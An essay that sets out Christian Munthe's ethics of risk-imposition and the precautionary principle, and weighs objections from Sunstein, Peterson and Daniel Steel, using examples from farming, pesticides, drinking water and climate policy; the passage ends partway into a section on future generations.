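# Christian Munthe's theory of precaution and its critics

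## What Munthe's theory says

The precautionary principle is a family of norms which hold that serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have established that the harm will occur. The idea spread through environmental and technology policy after 1992, when governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro declared that countries should take a "precautionary approach". Its supporters mostly point to past cases in which people adopted practices that looked valuable and learned only afterwards how much damage they did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also lists moral concern for the environment, human health and future generations, and the search for a rational way to choose when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes.

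On a weak version of the precautionary principle, policymakers may act on thin evidence when much is at stake. On a strong version, they have positive reason to act. Christian Munthe, a professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, is interested in the strong version in his encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle (version 2)* (2020). His full defence of precaution is a book, *The Price of Precaution and the Ethics of Risk* (2011). By the time he wrote it, critics had accused the principle of being unclear, impractical, arbitrary and morally unsound, often all at once. Munthe finds this combination curious, because anyone who wants to show that a principle is impractical or immoral must first know what it means.

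In the book he asks what could morally justify precaution, and answers with a theory of the ethics of imposing risks. His thesis is that a society must be prepared to give something up for the sake of caution if it is to act defensibly, but that it can give up too much. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, later admitted that by focusing on ethics he had given less room to matters that a philosopher of science or a decision theorist would probably care about more.

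### The requirement of precaution

Munthe's central norm is the requirement of precaution. Under it, we (or society) have reason to ensure that nobody undertakes an activity that may produce great harm, unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. In calling this a reason, Munthe claims only that the possibility of great harm counts against an activity, not that it always rules the activity out.

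As it stands, the requirement yields no verdict on any actual technology, because three of its phrases still need filling in.

The phrase "may produce great harm" determines which activities the requirement covers. One could set this threshold by probability, which would exclude very unlikely harms, or by the size of the harm, so that even a remote chance of catastrophe is enough. One could also combine the two, as nuclear regulators in effect do when they guard against accidents that are very unlikely and very bad. In *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for a Swiss federal ethics committee, Munthe (2017) points out that a lower threshold makes a regulatory system more expensive because officials must examine more technologies. He thinks the threshold belongs somewhere between the extremes and concedes that it is hard to be more specific without controversy.

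For Munthe, a risk is "too serious" when people may not impose it on others. Whether it is too serious always depends on the benefits the activity offers and what the other options would bring, as well as on the size of the risk. An activity that carries some risk and no chance of benefit is ruled out immediately.

The word "shown" sets the standard of proof. If regulators demanded absolute certainty, no activity would pass, since nobody can have that certainty about an empirical matter, but if they accepted a manufacturer's assurance without evidence, the requirement would have no effect.

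In his lecture slides *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe insists that the answers to these questions must be plausible together. That seems right, because a demanding standard of proof for a few technologies may burden society less than a lax one for everything. He leaves open what counts as harm. Someone who thinks that only human beings matter morally and someone who also values ecosystems can both adopt the requirement, though they will disagree about which activities it covers.

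### Recklessness and negligence

Munthe bases the requirement on two assumptions about responsibility. The first is that we have an ethical reason not to expose people to risks unless this is necessary for sufficiently important benefits. People who impose risks without matching benefits are reckless. The second is that we should have sufficiently good information when we make decisions that may expose others to risk. People who decide on poor information that they could have improved are negligent.

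Munthe's discussion of farming offers plausible examples of both recklessness and negligence. Selling a new herbicide-tolerant crop looks reckless if it mainly brings a modest profit to the company that sells both the crop and the herbicide, while weeds that develop resistance could harm a much wider group. His criticism of regulators describes something closer to negligence. He complains that regulators, in the European Union among other places, assess genetically modified organisms one product at a time, so nobody examines the combined effects of similar products across a large territory over many years.

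Recklessness and negligence also have different remedies. A developer can remedy recklessness by dropping the plan or by adding safeguards until the balance of risk and benefit is acceptable. Further study does not help if the benefits are trivial and everyone already understands the risks. The remedy for negligence is to postpone the decision or improve the information behind it, which even a plan that looks excellent may need if nobody has checked the figures.

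Munthe compares recklessness and negligence to their legal namesakes, but only loosely. In law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, while negligence covers many kinds of careless conduct. Munthe uses the words to identify where a decision went wrong. Under his resulting standard of responsible risk-taking, a decision is better or worse depending on how well it balances risks, chances of benefit and the quality of the evidence. Luck does not affect this assessment, so a company that releases an untested chemical has decided negligently even if it happens to hurt nobody.

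### The price of precaution

Munthe calls the disadvantages of caution the price of precaution. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019), an article on threats to humanity's existence, divides them into direct, indirect and opportunity costs. The direct costs are the money and time that go into safeguards and studies, which people could have spent on more certain benefits. The indirect costs are the new risks these measures may create and the immediate harm they may do, for instance to animals used in experiments. The opportunity costs are the benefits of the activity that people go without while they wait. An economist would also count money diverted from other uses as an opportunity cost, so the labels overlap, but the argument does not depend on them.

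Delaying a new activity can withhold something good, but if the activity would replace a harmful one, delay also prolongs the harm, which is worse. Munthe bases his main example on this point, in a passage from his 2011 book that he quotes at length in the Swiss report.

Suppose that we are considering a genetically modified crop that gives a rich enough harvest without the toxins and artificial fertilisers that present crops need. Modern farming does serious environmental damage, and the new crop would reduce it. But there are also scenarios, probable enough by the lights of current expertise to take seriously, in which the crop alters the ecosystem so much that human beings and many sentient animals suffer very serious harm. (The crop is imaginary. Munthe notes that the modified crops companies actually sell are largely ones that tolerate herbicides and pesticides, and that the companies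 sell the chemicals along with them.)

Under the requirement of precaution, farmers should not plant the crop until someone has shown that it does not bring too serious risks. The old farming continues while researchers test the crop, and the tests have no natural end, because researchers can always extend or refine their evidence. On a strict enough reading of the requirement, then, present farming goes on damaging the environment indefinitely in order to protect the environment from the new crop. Munthe expects most people to regard this as "moral lunacy", because the protection is not worth that much actual harm. But he thinks it would be "just as preposterous" to plant the crop on a large scale at once, with no precautions against disaster.

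The example is well chosen because either choice could damage nature, so ranking the environment above profit, or safety above progress, doesn't resolve it. A cautious person still has to decide which danger to guard against, and for how long.

The case rests, though, on two intuitions about extremes, which Munthe attributes to most of us and does not defend further in the passage. They are hard to reject, but they show only that we should do some testing and not test endlessly, and Munthe claims no more than this. He then asks how much actual damage we should accept to investigate a possible disaster, and says that any more precise version of precaution needs arguments for its answer. He sees the same problem in climate policy, where preventive measures cost money and may lead to deaths, their effects are uncertain, and people disagree about whether the sacrifice is too large or too small.

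### Degrees instead of bans

If endless testing and immediate use are both wrong, it is natural to treat precaution as a matter of degree. Munthe also makes a more general argument for this view against Hans Jonas, the German thinker who in 1979 proposed an absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however small the risk.

People can obey a ban on lying by not lying, but they cannot obey a ban on risking an outcome, because every available option, including carrying on as before, brings some slight chance of it. A principle built on such a ban would forbid every option, a defect Munthe calls decisional paralysis. At most, people can choose less serious risks over more serious ones, which is already a matter of degree.

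In the book, Munthe describes a scale from extreme precaution to a complete lack of it. The midpoint is risk neutrality, where risks of harm and chances of benefit of equal expected size cancel out. Responsible decisions lie between extreme precaution and the midpoint, while decisions past the midpoint show an irresponsible lack of precaution.

Thinking in degrees makes it easier to see intermediate options. In the crop case, researchers could spend a fair amount of time on the ecological questions, and the authorities would then decide based on the information available. Or breeders could make the plants sterile so they can't spread. Munthe explains that such barriers have drawbacks too. Farmers could no longer save seed from one harvest to plant the next year, and only those who could afford new seed every year would keep using the crop, so its environmental benefit would shrink as well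 as its risk.

Munthe restates the farming case in terms of reasons. The uncertain ecological effects of a new crop give us a reason to investigate first and tolerate more pesticide and fertiliser in the meantime. The prospect of using less of both gives us a reason to go ahead. Neither reason is conclusive, so we must balance them.

This leaves governments free to ban things. Munthe includes simple bans and moratoria among the forms of regulation, and he accepts that rigid rules may have a place inside a system that people justify by weighing. He objects to treating a risk or a gap in our knowledge as enough by itself to settle the question. A ban, too, has to be worth what people give up for it, and it may stop being so once scientists learn more or better alternatives appear.

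### Why standard ethics leaves the matter open

Munthe argues that the right degree of precaution cannot be derived from an established moral theory, because moral philosophers usually take the action or its outcome as given and then judge it. But the person deciding whether to plant the crop does not know whether it will repair farming or wreck an ecosystem, and she needs to know whether she may take that risk.

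Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Those who look to actual results can say that planting the crop is right if all goes well and wrong if disaster follows. Even if that is true, it doesn't help her decide now, and it leaves out the idea that taking the chance could itself be wrong. The book makes this argument under the heading "Factualism and the Silence on Risks".

According to Munthe, other traditions have different problems. Defenders of rights can condemn harm, but to condemn the risk of harm they have to assume that exposure to a risk is itself a harm or loss, which is what they need to show. Natural law theorists struggle to give even a basic coherent account of why imposing a risk could be wrong in itself. Virtue ethicists can praise a cautious character, but Munthe thinks that when we assess public policy, we should look first at the options, the evidence and the likely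 results, and only then, if at all, at the personal qualities of the people in charge.

We also can't avoid the problem by having moral theory set the values and risk analysts do the calculations, because sometimes the uncertain outcome is itself a moral wrong. For example, critics of some modified crops argue that farmers who depend on a single seed company risk unjust exploitation. If the same crop would cut herbicide use, someone has to weigh a possible injustice against a possible environmental gain. Munthe observes that wrongs do not come in amounts as readily as harms and benefits do.

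Consequentialists can reply that they account for risk by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results and recommending the option with the highest total. Munthe's complaint therefore fits them less well than it fits those who judge by actual results. He objects instead that consequentialists who weigh outcomes by probability have trouble justifying any particular way of balancing risks and chances against harms and benefits that really occur. He adds that a sum over fixed options and fixed probabilities omits much of what precaution involves, since decision-makers can also wait, learn more and perhaps discover new options.

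Munthe is less clear about how far traditional ethical theory falls short. In the slides he describes it as typically offering no guidance here, but in the 2020 entry he writes only that justifying the precautionary principle may require some innovation in ethical theory. The weaker claim is enough for his purpose, which is to judge decisions to impose risks directly, by the standard of responsible risk-taking.

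Critics raise three questions about this project. The first is whether it avoids forbidding everything. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that strong precautionary principles cannot avoid this, though he was criticizing the principle in general, six years before Munthe's book. The second is whether precaution needs an ethical theory of its own. Munthe believes it does, and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sides with him, while the philosopher of science Daniel Steel proposes doing without one. The third is whether anyone can work out from the theory how much precaution is enough.

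## Does the theory avoid forbidding everything?

The best-known argument that precaution forbids everything is in Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein was not writing about Munthe, so it is not obvious whether the argument applies to Munthe's theory.

### Risks on all sides

Sunstein's argument concerns the strongest versions of the principle. As *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes them, anyone who creates a possible risk bears the burden of proof, and the state must regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

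Suppose a government applies such a version to nuclear power. A reactor might melt down, so the government must restrict reactors. But the restriction creates its own risks, for instance if power companies burn more coal instead, so the principle forbids the restriction too. It also forbids doing nothing, which keeps the original danger, and half-measures, which keep part of that danger and add part of the new one. Sunstein concludes that the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between", and so leads to no policy at all.

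If the precautionary principle forbids every option, it is odd that so many people find it helpful. Sunstein's explanation is that they notice only some of the risks, so the principle seems to favor one option over the others. Someone who is afraid of flying may not think about the risks of driving, and someone who avoids medication may ignore the risks of leaving an illness untreated. Sunstein draws on cognitive psychology to explain why. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it, which is one reason air travel worries them more than heat waves do. They also focus on the worst outcome and neglect its probability, mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume that nature is benign, and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere in the system.

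The psychology alone doesn't establish the objection. If some version of the principle gives guidance even when every risk is considered, these biases explain only how people misapply precaution. Sunstein also doesn't conclude that governments should do less. He wants far more aggressive action against smoking and significant steps against global warming, and he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

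The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm had made a related charge a few years earlier, in reply to Walter Glannon, who had urged a precautionary approach to therapies that would extend the human lifespan. *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (Harris and Holm 2002) argued that such an approach involves "incoherence and irresolvable paradox" and that nobody had given persuasive reasons for a moratorium on the research.

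### Thresholds and framing

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, including Hansson, replied to this family of objections before Sunstein's book appeared. Their *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002) takes up the accusation that the principle is absolutist. It imagines a food colouring that carries a cancer risk of one in ten billion billion over a seventy-year life. An absolutist principle would ban the colouring because cancer is a serious harm and manufacturers could do without the colouring, even though it adds practically nothing to the risk people already run. Sweden's national association of fishermen had objected to a proposed environmental code for a similar reason, arguing that precaution would rule out all fishing.

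Sandin and colleagues answer that precaution requires some evidence of a hazard, not just the possibility of one. Legislators can specify how much evidence they want, as Sweden did in a 1985 chemicals law that required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Or regulators can adopt a *de minimis* rule and ignore any risk below a set probability. A more cautious regulator would set that probability lower.

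This resolves the food colouring case, but Sunstein's argument also covers cases with substantial risks on both sides. Sandin and colleagues discuss one in which pesticides may damage the environment, but giving them up in a poor country may lead to crop failure and famine. They attribute the problem to how the decision is framed. Anyone who considers crop protection but ignores nutrition may choose badly under any decision rule, including maximizing expected utility. They propose applying the precautionary principle to the precautions too.

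Applying the principle to both the pesticide and the ban doesn't help if the principle forbids whatever it applies to. It would then forbid both, which is how Sunstein concludes that the principle leads to paralysis.

Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that thresholds have the same weakness. He treats paralysis as half of what he calls the dilemma objection. Critics can call the principle trivial if it is read weakly, as saying that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of serious threats, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. If it is read strongly, it demands precaution against every scientifically plausible and serious hazard, and critics can call that irrational because regulations carry hazards too. A threshold of evidence doesn't solve this problem for the strong reading, because the principle counts both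 for and against a precaution whenever the precaution's side effects also pass the threshold.

Steel also rejects two other defences. Sandin later suggested judging a precaution only in relation to the danger it is meant to prevent, so that antibiotics before surgery count as a precaution against infection regardless of the risk of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm, and thinks the suggestion strengthens the complaint of critics like Sunstein about selective attention. Other defenders appeal to the common view that the duty not to do harm is weightier than the duty to do good. Steel, citing Munthe, replies that a government acts when it passes a regulation, so any harm the regulation does falls under the weightier duty.

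### Comparing every option

Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, accepts that paralysis is a serious fault but argues that only some versions of the principle have it. He thinks the critics have found a condition that any sound version must meet, but have not shown that no version can meet it.

Some critics assume that the principle can escape paradox only by exempting the status quo from scrutiny, which would be arbitrary because carrying on as before may be very dangerous. Munthe answers that a version of the principle can cover the status quo like any other option. Other critics assume that the principle must ignore scientific information about which option is riskier, but Munthe sees no reason why it must. He also thinks Sunstein begs the question by tracing precaution to human irrationality, because this assumes that any version of the principle that differs from standard cost-benefit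 analysis is unjustified.

Like the versions Sunstein attacks, Munthe's requirement of precaution puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. But it treats a risk as a reason against an option, while those versions forbid the option, and whether a risk is too serious depends partly on the alternatives. In the pesticide case, there is a reason against spraying and a reason against a ban, and an official has to judge which is weightier. As long as her ranking of the options is not circular, at least one option has no better alternative. A principle that rejects options only in favour of better ones therefore cannot reject them all.

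Too strict a standard of proof can still cause paralysis. Munthe (2011) discusses decisional paralysis directly after proof standards, in the part of his book about the word "show". If regulators demanded certainty, they would have to reject both the spraying and the ban before comparing them. So the evidence they demand also has to depend on the situation, including what would be lost by waiting for more.

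This way of avoiding paralysis invites the charge of triviality, since hardly anyone denies that a chance of great harm is some reason for care. Steel makes a similar complaint against the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who builds his account of precaution around cases where, among other conditions, a precaution requires giving up very little and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe. Sunstein would also take the precaution in those cases, but finds them unhelpful because real environmental policy involves hard trade-offs. Munthe addresses hard trade-offs, so his principle isn't trivial in the way Gardiner's is, but its content depends on how he weighs the risks and whether his weighing differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

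### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 Martin Peterson, who had co-written the 2002 defence, published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. Unlike Sunstein, Peterson argues that the principle conflicts with other conditions on rational choice, even if it never contradicts itself. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems. It concerns people who can say which outcomes are better and which are more likely, but have no numerical probabilities. Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to call for precaution. The precautionary premise is that if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the two outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, we should prefer the safer act. The Archimedean condition allows trade-offs.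 If an act becomes less attractive because a good outcome becomes more likely and a better one less likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Peterson derives a contradiction from these two premises and two standard conditions on preferences. Roughly, the Archimedean condition yields two acts that are equally good although one is safer, while the precautionary premise requires us to prefer the safer one.

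Boyer-Kassem accepts that the theorem follows from its premises but disputes the premises themselves. The theorem presupposes that decision-makers can list the possible outcomes, and in some of the most important cases they cannot. For example, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of chlorofluorocarbons. He also objects that, under the precautionary premise, only the most likely fatal outcome of each act counts. A team might have two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. One method would kill the team in a single, fairly likely scenario. The other would kill them in many scenarios, each less likely than that one but more likely in total. The premise ranks the second method higher, even though it is more dangerous, but ranks it lower if we describe the many scenarios as one.

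His last and most fundamental objection is that people who believe in precaution never accepted the Archimedean condition, because they hold that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit makes up for them. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, responded that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

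Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since derived the same conflict from much weaker premises. Stewart's version doesn't require a complete ranking of options. Its trade-off condition requires only one pair of options in which the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. A defender of the precautionary premise must therefore deny that any such pair exists.

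Peterson and Stewart state their theorems for precaution in general, but they can be applied to Munthe's theory. He wants to balance risks against benefits, so he must accept at least some trade-offs. He can then avoid the contradiction only by giving up the precautionary premise, which Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. A gradual theory gives it up anyway, because a higher chance of disaster counts against an act, perhaps heavily, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

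Munthe therefore avoids the problem in the opposite way from Boyer-Kassem, who defends precaution by holding that nothing can compensate for some outcomes. Boyer-Kassem's view is closer to Jonas's absolute ban on risking human extinction than to anything in Munthe. Munthe's solution would no longer work if he gave catastrophes so much weight that no realistic benefit could offset them, because he would then be following Peterson's premise in practice.

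### Testing the precaution or testing the principle

Steel answers the charge of paralysis with a condition he calls consistency. He builds each version of the precautionary principle from three parts: a kind of harm, a level of knowledge and a recommended precaution. One version might be "Ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm." To be consistent, a version that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. If no version can consistently recommend a step in the circumstances, precaution cannot justify that step. Steel illustrates this with pre-emptive war and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Sunstein notes that President George W. Bush had defended the invasion in precautionary terms.

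Munthe's own condition is that a sound principle must not systematically forbid every option. In a 2015 review, he calls Steel's book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution so far, but reports that Steel treats this condition as a "misunderstanding" of consistency. According to Munthe, Steel expects consistency itself to "eliminate versions of PP [the precautionary principle] that ban everything". Munthe is briefly summarizing a criticism of his own view, so Steel's reasons may be fuller than the review suggests.

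Munthe replies that consistency is a condition on precautions, while the condition against paralysis applies to the principle itself. A precaution can be consistent, given some version of the principle, whether or not that version is justified. A version that never yields a consistent precaution would be "practically inert", he writes, but that doesn't show it to be wrong. He compares it to a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns, which may be valid even though nobody will ever have occasion to apply it.

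The rule "forbid whatever may cause grave harm" can forbid every option. If a regulator can only permit a pesticide or ban it, and spraying may poison people while a ban may lead to famine, the rule forbids both.

Under Steel's test, a proposed precaution fails if the rule that justifies it also forbids it. The rule justifies banning the pesticide because spraying may cause grave harm, but it also forbids the ban because the ban may cause grave harm. If the regulator instead treats permitting the pesticide as a precaution against famine, that fails for the same reason. The rule therefore cannot justify either option, but the regulator cannot decide from consistency alone whether to discard it.

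Munthe rejects a rule that forbids any action that may cause grave harm. When both of a regulator's options may cause such harm, the rule forbids both, so she will break it whatever she does. Munthe objects only to principles that systematically forbid every option, so one such case would not be enough for him to reject the rule. But almost anything a regulator does may cause grave harm, so the rule will forbid every option in case after case.

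Suppose a harmless substitute for the pesticide becomes available. Requiring farmers to use it passes Steel's test, so the regulator may cite the rule to support that requirement. A ban without the substitute still fails the test even though the rule no longer forbids every option, so inconsistency and paralysis are different defects. Munthe would still reject the rule because of its results in other cases, but a better principle would presumably recommend the substitute too, and both tests would then support the same decision.

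Munthe is right that the conditions differ, but he makes Steel's position look weaker than it is. A rule that forbids every option also forbids every precaution anyone might use it to justify, so nobody who follows Steel would act on it. Steel can also reject such a rule directly. His most basic requirement is that governments should not let uncertainty stop them from acting against serious environmental threats, and he adds that we should avoid versions of the principle that turn scientific uncertainty into paralysis. He seems to be thinking mainly of people who wait for proof before they act, but a rule that forbids every step because each might do harm arguably causes paralysis too. He also explicitly lets proportionality, which includes consistency, influence which version to use in a given application.

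The dispute between Munthe and Steel matters little for answering Sunstein, since neither philosopher would act on a rule that forbids everything. Munthe thinks the two conditions could be combined "without much fuss". The dispute matters more to the regulator who has no substitute for the pesticide and must either permit or ban it. Steel can offer her other versions of the precautionary principle, with different thresholds of harm or evidence, and if none of them consistently recommends a precaution, he can say that the principle does not settle her case. Munthe can't give that answer, because responsible risk-taking is a standard for every decision that imposes risks on others, so he needs to tell her how to weigh the poisoning against the famine.

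## Does precaution need its own ethical theory?

A regulator who must weigh poisoning against famine needs some basis for deciding how much each should count. Munthe thinks this basis has to come from an ethics of risk, while Steel thinks governments can justify precaution without one.

### Steel's alternative

Steel starts from the "meta-precautionary principle", his requirement that uncertainty should not stop governments from acting against serious environmental threats. It is "meta" because it only excludes decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, and does not pick a policy. In Steel's example, it cannot tell a government whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. But it does exclude a rule that permits a precaution only after someone has shown that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Under that rule, a government that cannot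 yet estimate the benefits would have to wait, perhaps for decades, so the meta-principle is less trivial than it sounds.

A government needs a particular version of the precautionary principle to choose a policy. Each version has three parts, which Steel calls its "tripod": a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Under one version, a government should phase out or heavily restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. Under another, people should switch to a feasible alternative, if one exists, when there is some evidence of irreversible harm. Steel leaves all three parts adjustable because he thinks the right version depends on the case.

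Steel's requirement of proportionality limits what a version of the precautionary principle can justify. It requires that a version not recommend against the same precaution it recommends (consistency), and that a government prefer the less costly of the precautions a version can consistently recommend (efficiency). Steel counts climate change as a possible catastrophe because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He does not count a carbon tax as one, at an estimated cost of 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050. A version aimed at catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it, and efficiency would favour any cheaper measure that worked as well.

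Steel's reason for accepting the meta-principle is historical. In his review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) quotes the central claim that environmental policy contains many cases of "prolonged and ultimately costly delays", while rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation are "relatively rare". If officials mostly act too late, they should lean toward acting sooner. Steel also examines supposed cases of excessive precaution and argues that they were rare or did little harm. He does not offer a theory of when it is wrong to impose a risk.

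### The charge of ethical baggage

In his book, Steel considers Munthe's approach but declines to follow it. According to Munthe's 2015 review, Steel thinks the approach would mean revisiting "controversial ethical theory baggage" and "assumes a non-consequentialist perspective".

The worry about basing precaution on a contested moral theory is reasonable. Governments that disagree about much in ethics have signed treaties calling for precaution. If the case for precaution depended on one such theory, any government that rejected the theory could feel justified in ignoring what the treaty calls for. An argument based on the record of harmful delays doesn't have this weakness, or at least has less of it.

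Munthe rejects the label "non-consequentialist". He places his theory with Hansson's and other work that questions the relevance of all the established families of ethical theory, whether consequentialist, non-consequentialist or based on virtue. Steel could reply that any theory that isn't consequentialist is non-consequentialist in the plain sense of the word. Most consequentialists would reject Munthe's view that deciding on poor information is a moral fault in itself, not just something that tends to have bad results.

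But Steel complained that Munthe *assumes* such a perspective. This is less fair, because Munthe argues for his doubts about consequentialism. In his Swiss report, Munthe also presents responsible risk-taking as something people can add to whatever they already believe about good and bad.

His starting points are also fairly ordinary. In the 2020 encyclopedia entry, Munthe notes that traffic rules, safety tests for medicines, measures against infectious disease and everyday complaints about reckless and inconsiderate behaviour all reflect the idea that people may not impose unjustified risks on others. A government can accept this much without adopting a whole moral theory. Munthe needs more moral theory to say how much more a harm counts than an equal benefit, since common sense does not settle that.

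Bioethicists commonly weigh four "mid-level" principles against one another (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), which people accept for different underlying reasons, without having to agree on an ethical theory. Per Sandin has suggested precaution as a fifth. This might seem to give Steel what he wants, a principle that people can share while disagreeing about its basis. Munthe replies that the principle still needs a more basic ethical theory to justify it. He is right that each person who accepts it needs a reason, though they needn't all have the same one. But when precaution conflicts with another principle, people who accept both for different reasons may weigh them differently.

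Steel also shows that one of Munthe's basic principles fits the tripod. Munthe grants this in his review without naming the principle, but the requirement of precaution would fit easily. Its harm condition is that an activity may produce great harm, its knowledge condition is that nobody has shown that the risks are not too serious, and its recommended precaution is to ensure that the activity does not go ahead. But for Munthe, calling a risk "too serious" is a moral judgement, so anyone applying this version has to make a moral judgement before knowing whether the knowledge condition holds. Munthe complains that Steel takes over the principle but ignores the ethical theory that was supposed to justify it and make it precise.

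At least one reader thought that the theory succeeded in this. The publisher Springer's page for Munthe's book quotes a review that calls his argument for the requirement of precaution as a moral norm "convincing". This is weak evidence, because Springer names neither the reviewer nor the journal and has cut some text, possibly a reservation, just before the praise for Munthe's main argument. The journal *Ethics, Policy and Environment* published a review of the book in 2014, but Springer does not indicate whether it is the one quoted. The quoted praise is for the requirement and its practical usability, and does not mention how Munthe weighs harms against benefits.

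### Efficiency and the level of precaution

Munthe next argues that efficiency minimises the cost of a given level of precaution but doesn't determine which level to choose. In the arsenic example, suppose a town can reach 10 parts per billion with either of two filters. Efficiency favours the cheaper one, but it doesn't settle whether the town should aim for 10 or pay more to reach 5, because the two limits give different amounts of protection.

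Munthe sees this as a gap in proportionality as a whole. People can set the harm and knowledge conditions in countless ways, and each setting can yield precautions that are consistent and efficient but differ greatly in what they require people to give up. He concludes that to get the decision rule he wants, Steel would have to dig "exactly in that place of ethics where he wants to avoid digging". In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe repeats the point and cites his own review of Steel's book alongside a 2016 review by the philosopher Stephen John. He doesn't quote John, so the citation doesn't show how far John would agree with him.

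Steel could answer that consistency rules out some of the strictest levels of precaution. If reaching 5 parts per billion would bankrupt the town and leave it without a water supply, the version that recommends the limit may also recommend against it. The meta-principle rules out some of the weakest levels, such as doing nothing until the science is complete. Steel also has a formal result, which Boyer-Kassem describes as an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of the principle. So Munthe exaggerates a little if he means that proportionality doesn't help at all in choosing a version.

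This still leaves a middle range, where most of the politics of drinking water probably falls. Boyer-Kassem, who admires the book and defends no ethical theory of his own in the review, concludes that Steel offers a family of versions and that applying his proposal requires value judgements. Even in the climate example, someone has to judge that severe harm to many millions of people is a catastrophe and that losing a few per cent of world output is not. Most people would agree, but they would be comparing two kinds of loss, and closer cases would be harder.

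Steel could also say that the precautionary principle was never meant to set the level. He distinguishes between what the principle recommends in a context and whether one should act on it there, and he could leave the second question, and perhaps much of the first, to politics. That position is defensible, but he would be conceding much of what Munthe wants, since the voters or ministers who choose the level will need reasons, and some of those reasons will be moral.

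Munthe's own theory doesn't pick a single level either. He writes that it would allow both quite high and quite low costs, depending on the circumstances. His only advantage over Steel here is that he offers an account of which circumstances matter and why. If that account is too vague to use, a regulator would be no better off with it than with Steel's adjustable tripod.

### What makes a delay an error

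Munthe's third objection is to the historical argument itself. Steel treats past delays as errors that call for correction, but calling a delay an error requires a standard for how much caution was appropriate. Munthe thinks Steel never supplies one, so Steel's theory "hangs in the air normatively speaking" and cannot establish that governments made errors, let alone that they should correct for them.

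Suppose a government waited thirty years to ban a mineral that destroyed miners' lungs, although doctors had reported the first cases early on. Steel can say that we don't need a theory of risk to see that something went wrong. Utilitarians, defenders of rights and economists who do cost-benefit analysis would all regret the outcome, and most would blame the government. This judgment does involve some moral standard, as Munthe says, but nearly everybody shares it. I think this defence of the meta-principle largely succeeds, and Munthe's phrase about hanging in the air is too strong.

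A bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, though. The government might have had good grounds for waiting and been unlucky, and luck doesn't count under Munthe's own standard of responsible risk-taking. Steel's best defense against this objection is his use of many cases. If officials had balanced the risks well, one would expect them to regulate too early about as often as too late, at least where the two mistakes are equally bad. Many more harmful delays than harmful rushes to regulate therefore suggest a bias.

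The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If a late ban leads to deaths and an unnecessary one reduces a company's profit, officials who weigh the two properly will accept many unnecessary bans to avoid one late one. The historical record would then contain far more false alarms than delays, and equal numbers would show that officials had been too lax. So nobody can infer the right amount of caution from the record without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. The record supports Steel's call to move environmental policy "toward greater balance", but governments can't determine from it alone how far to go.

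Another difficulty Munthe mentions is that it is quite uncertain whether applying the precautionary principle would have made things better. Officials who followed it might have restricted the wrong substance, or replaced it with something worse. If Steel takes for granted that they would have done better, he assumes what he wants to prove. He has a good answer in cases like that of the mineral, where there were early warnings and a ban would have worked. But he needs enough such cases to support the general claim, and whether he has them is mostly a question for historians.

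The argument's scope is also in doubt. Boyer-Kassem observes that the record supports a fairly narrow version of the principle, which covers public policy on health and environmental catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. Steel uses the principle more widely. He refuses to limit it to catastrophes or tie it to a fixed standard of evidence, and he discusses pre-emptive war and even one person's decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet.

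Boyer-Kassem thinks more history could justify some of this. People who know they habitually overestimate how well they drive could correct for it as Steel wants governments to, and economic policy may have a similar record. But he thinks anyone who wants to cover lesser harms or weaker evidence will need value judgements and ethics. This is close to Munthe's conclusion, though Boyer-Kassem finds Steel's book very convincing overall.

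A related difference would appear if environmental regulators became so careful that they did harm by delaying no more often than by rushing. Steel's historical reason for leaning towards caution would disappear, because it was a reason to correct a bias. Munthe's reason would remain, as he holds that imposing a risk on someone always needs a justification. Steel may well be content with this, since a correction that people drop once it has worked is not obviously worse than a permanent duty.

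### Future generations

Munthe finds a further example in Steel's treatment of the distant future. Economists often discount future harms, counting them for less the later they occur. Steel wants to defend the opposite view, taken from the philosopher John Broome, that we should be impartial between generations. He considers plans that several generations would have to carry out in stages, such as a long programme to cut emissions. A rational planner has to ask whether later generations will be willing to continue the plan, and Steel hopes to derive impartiality from this practical need rather than from ethical theory.

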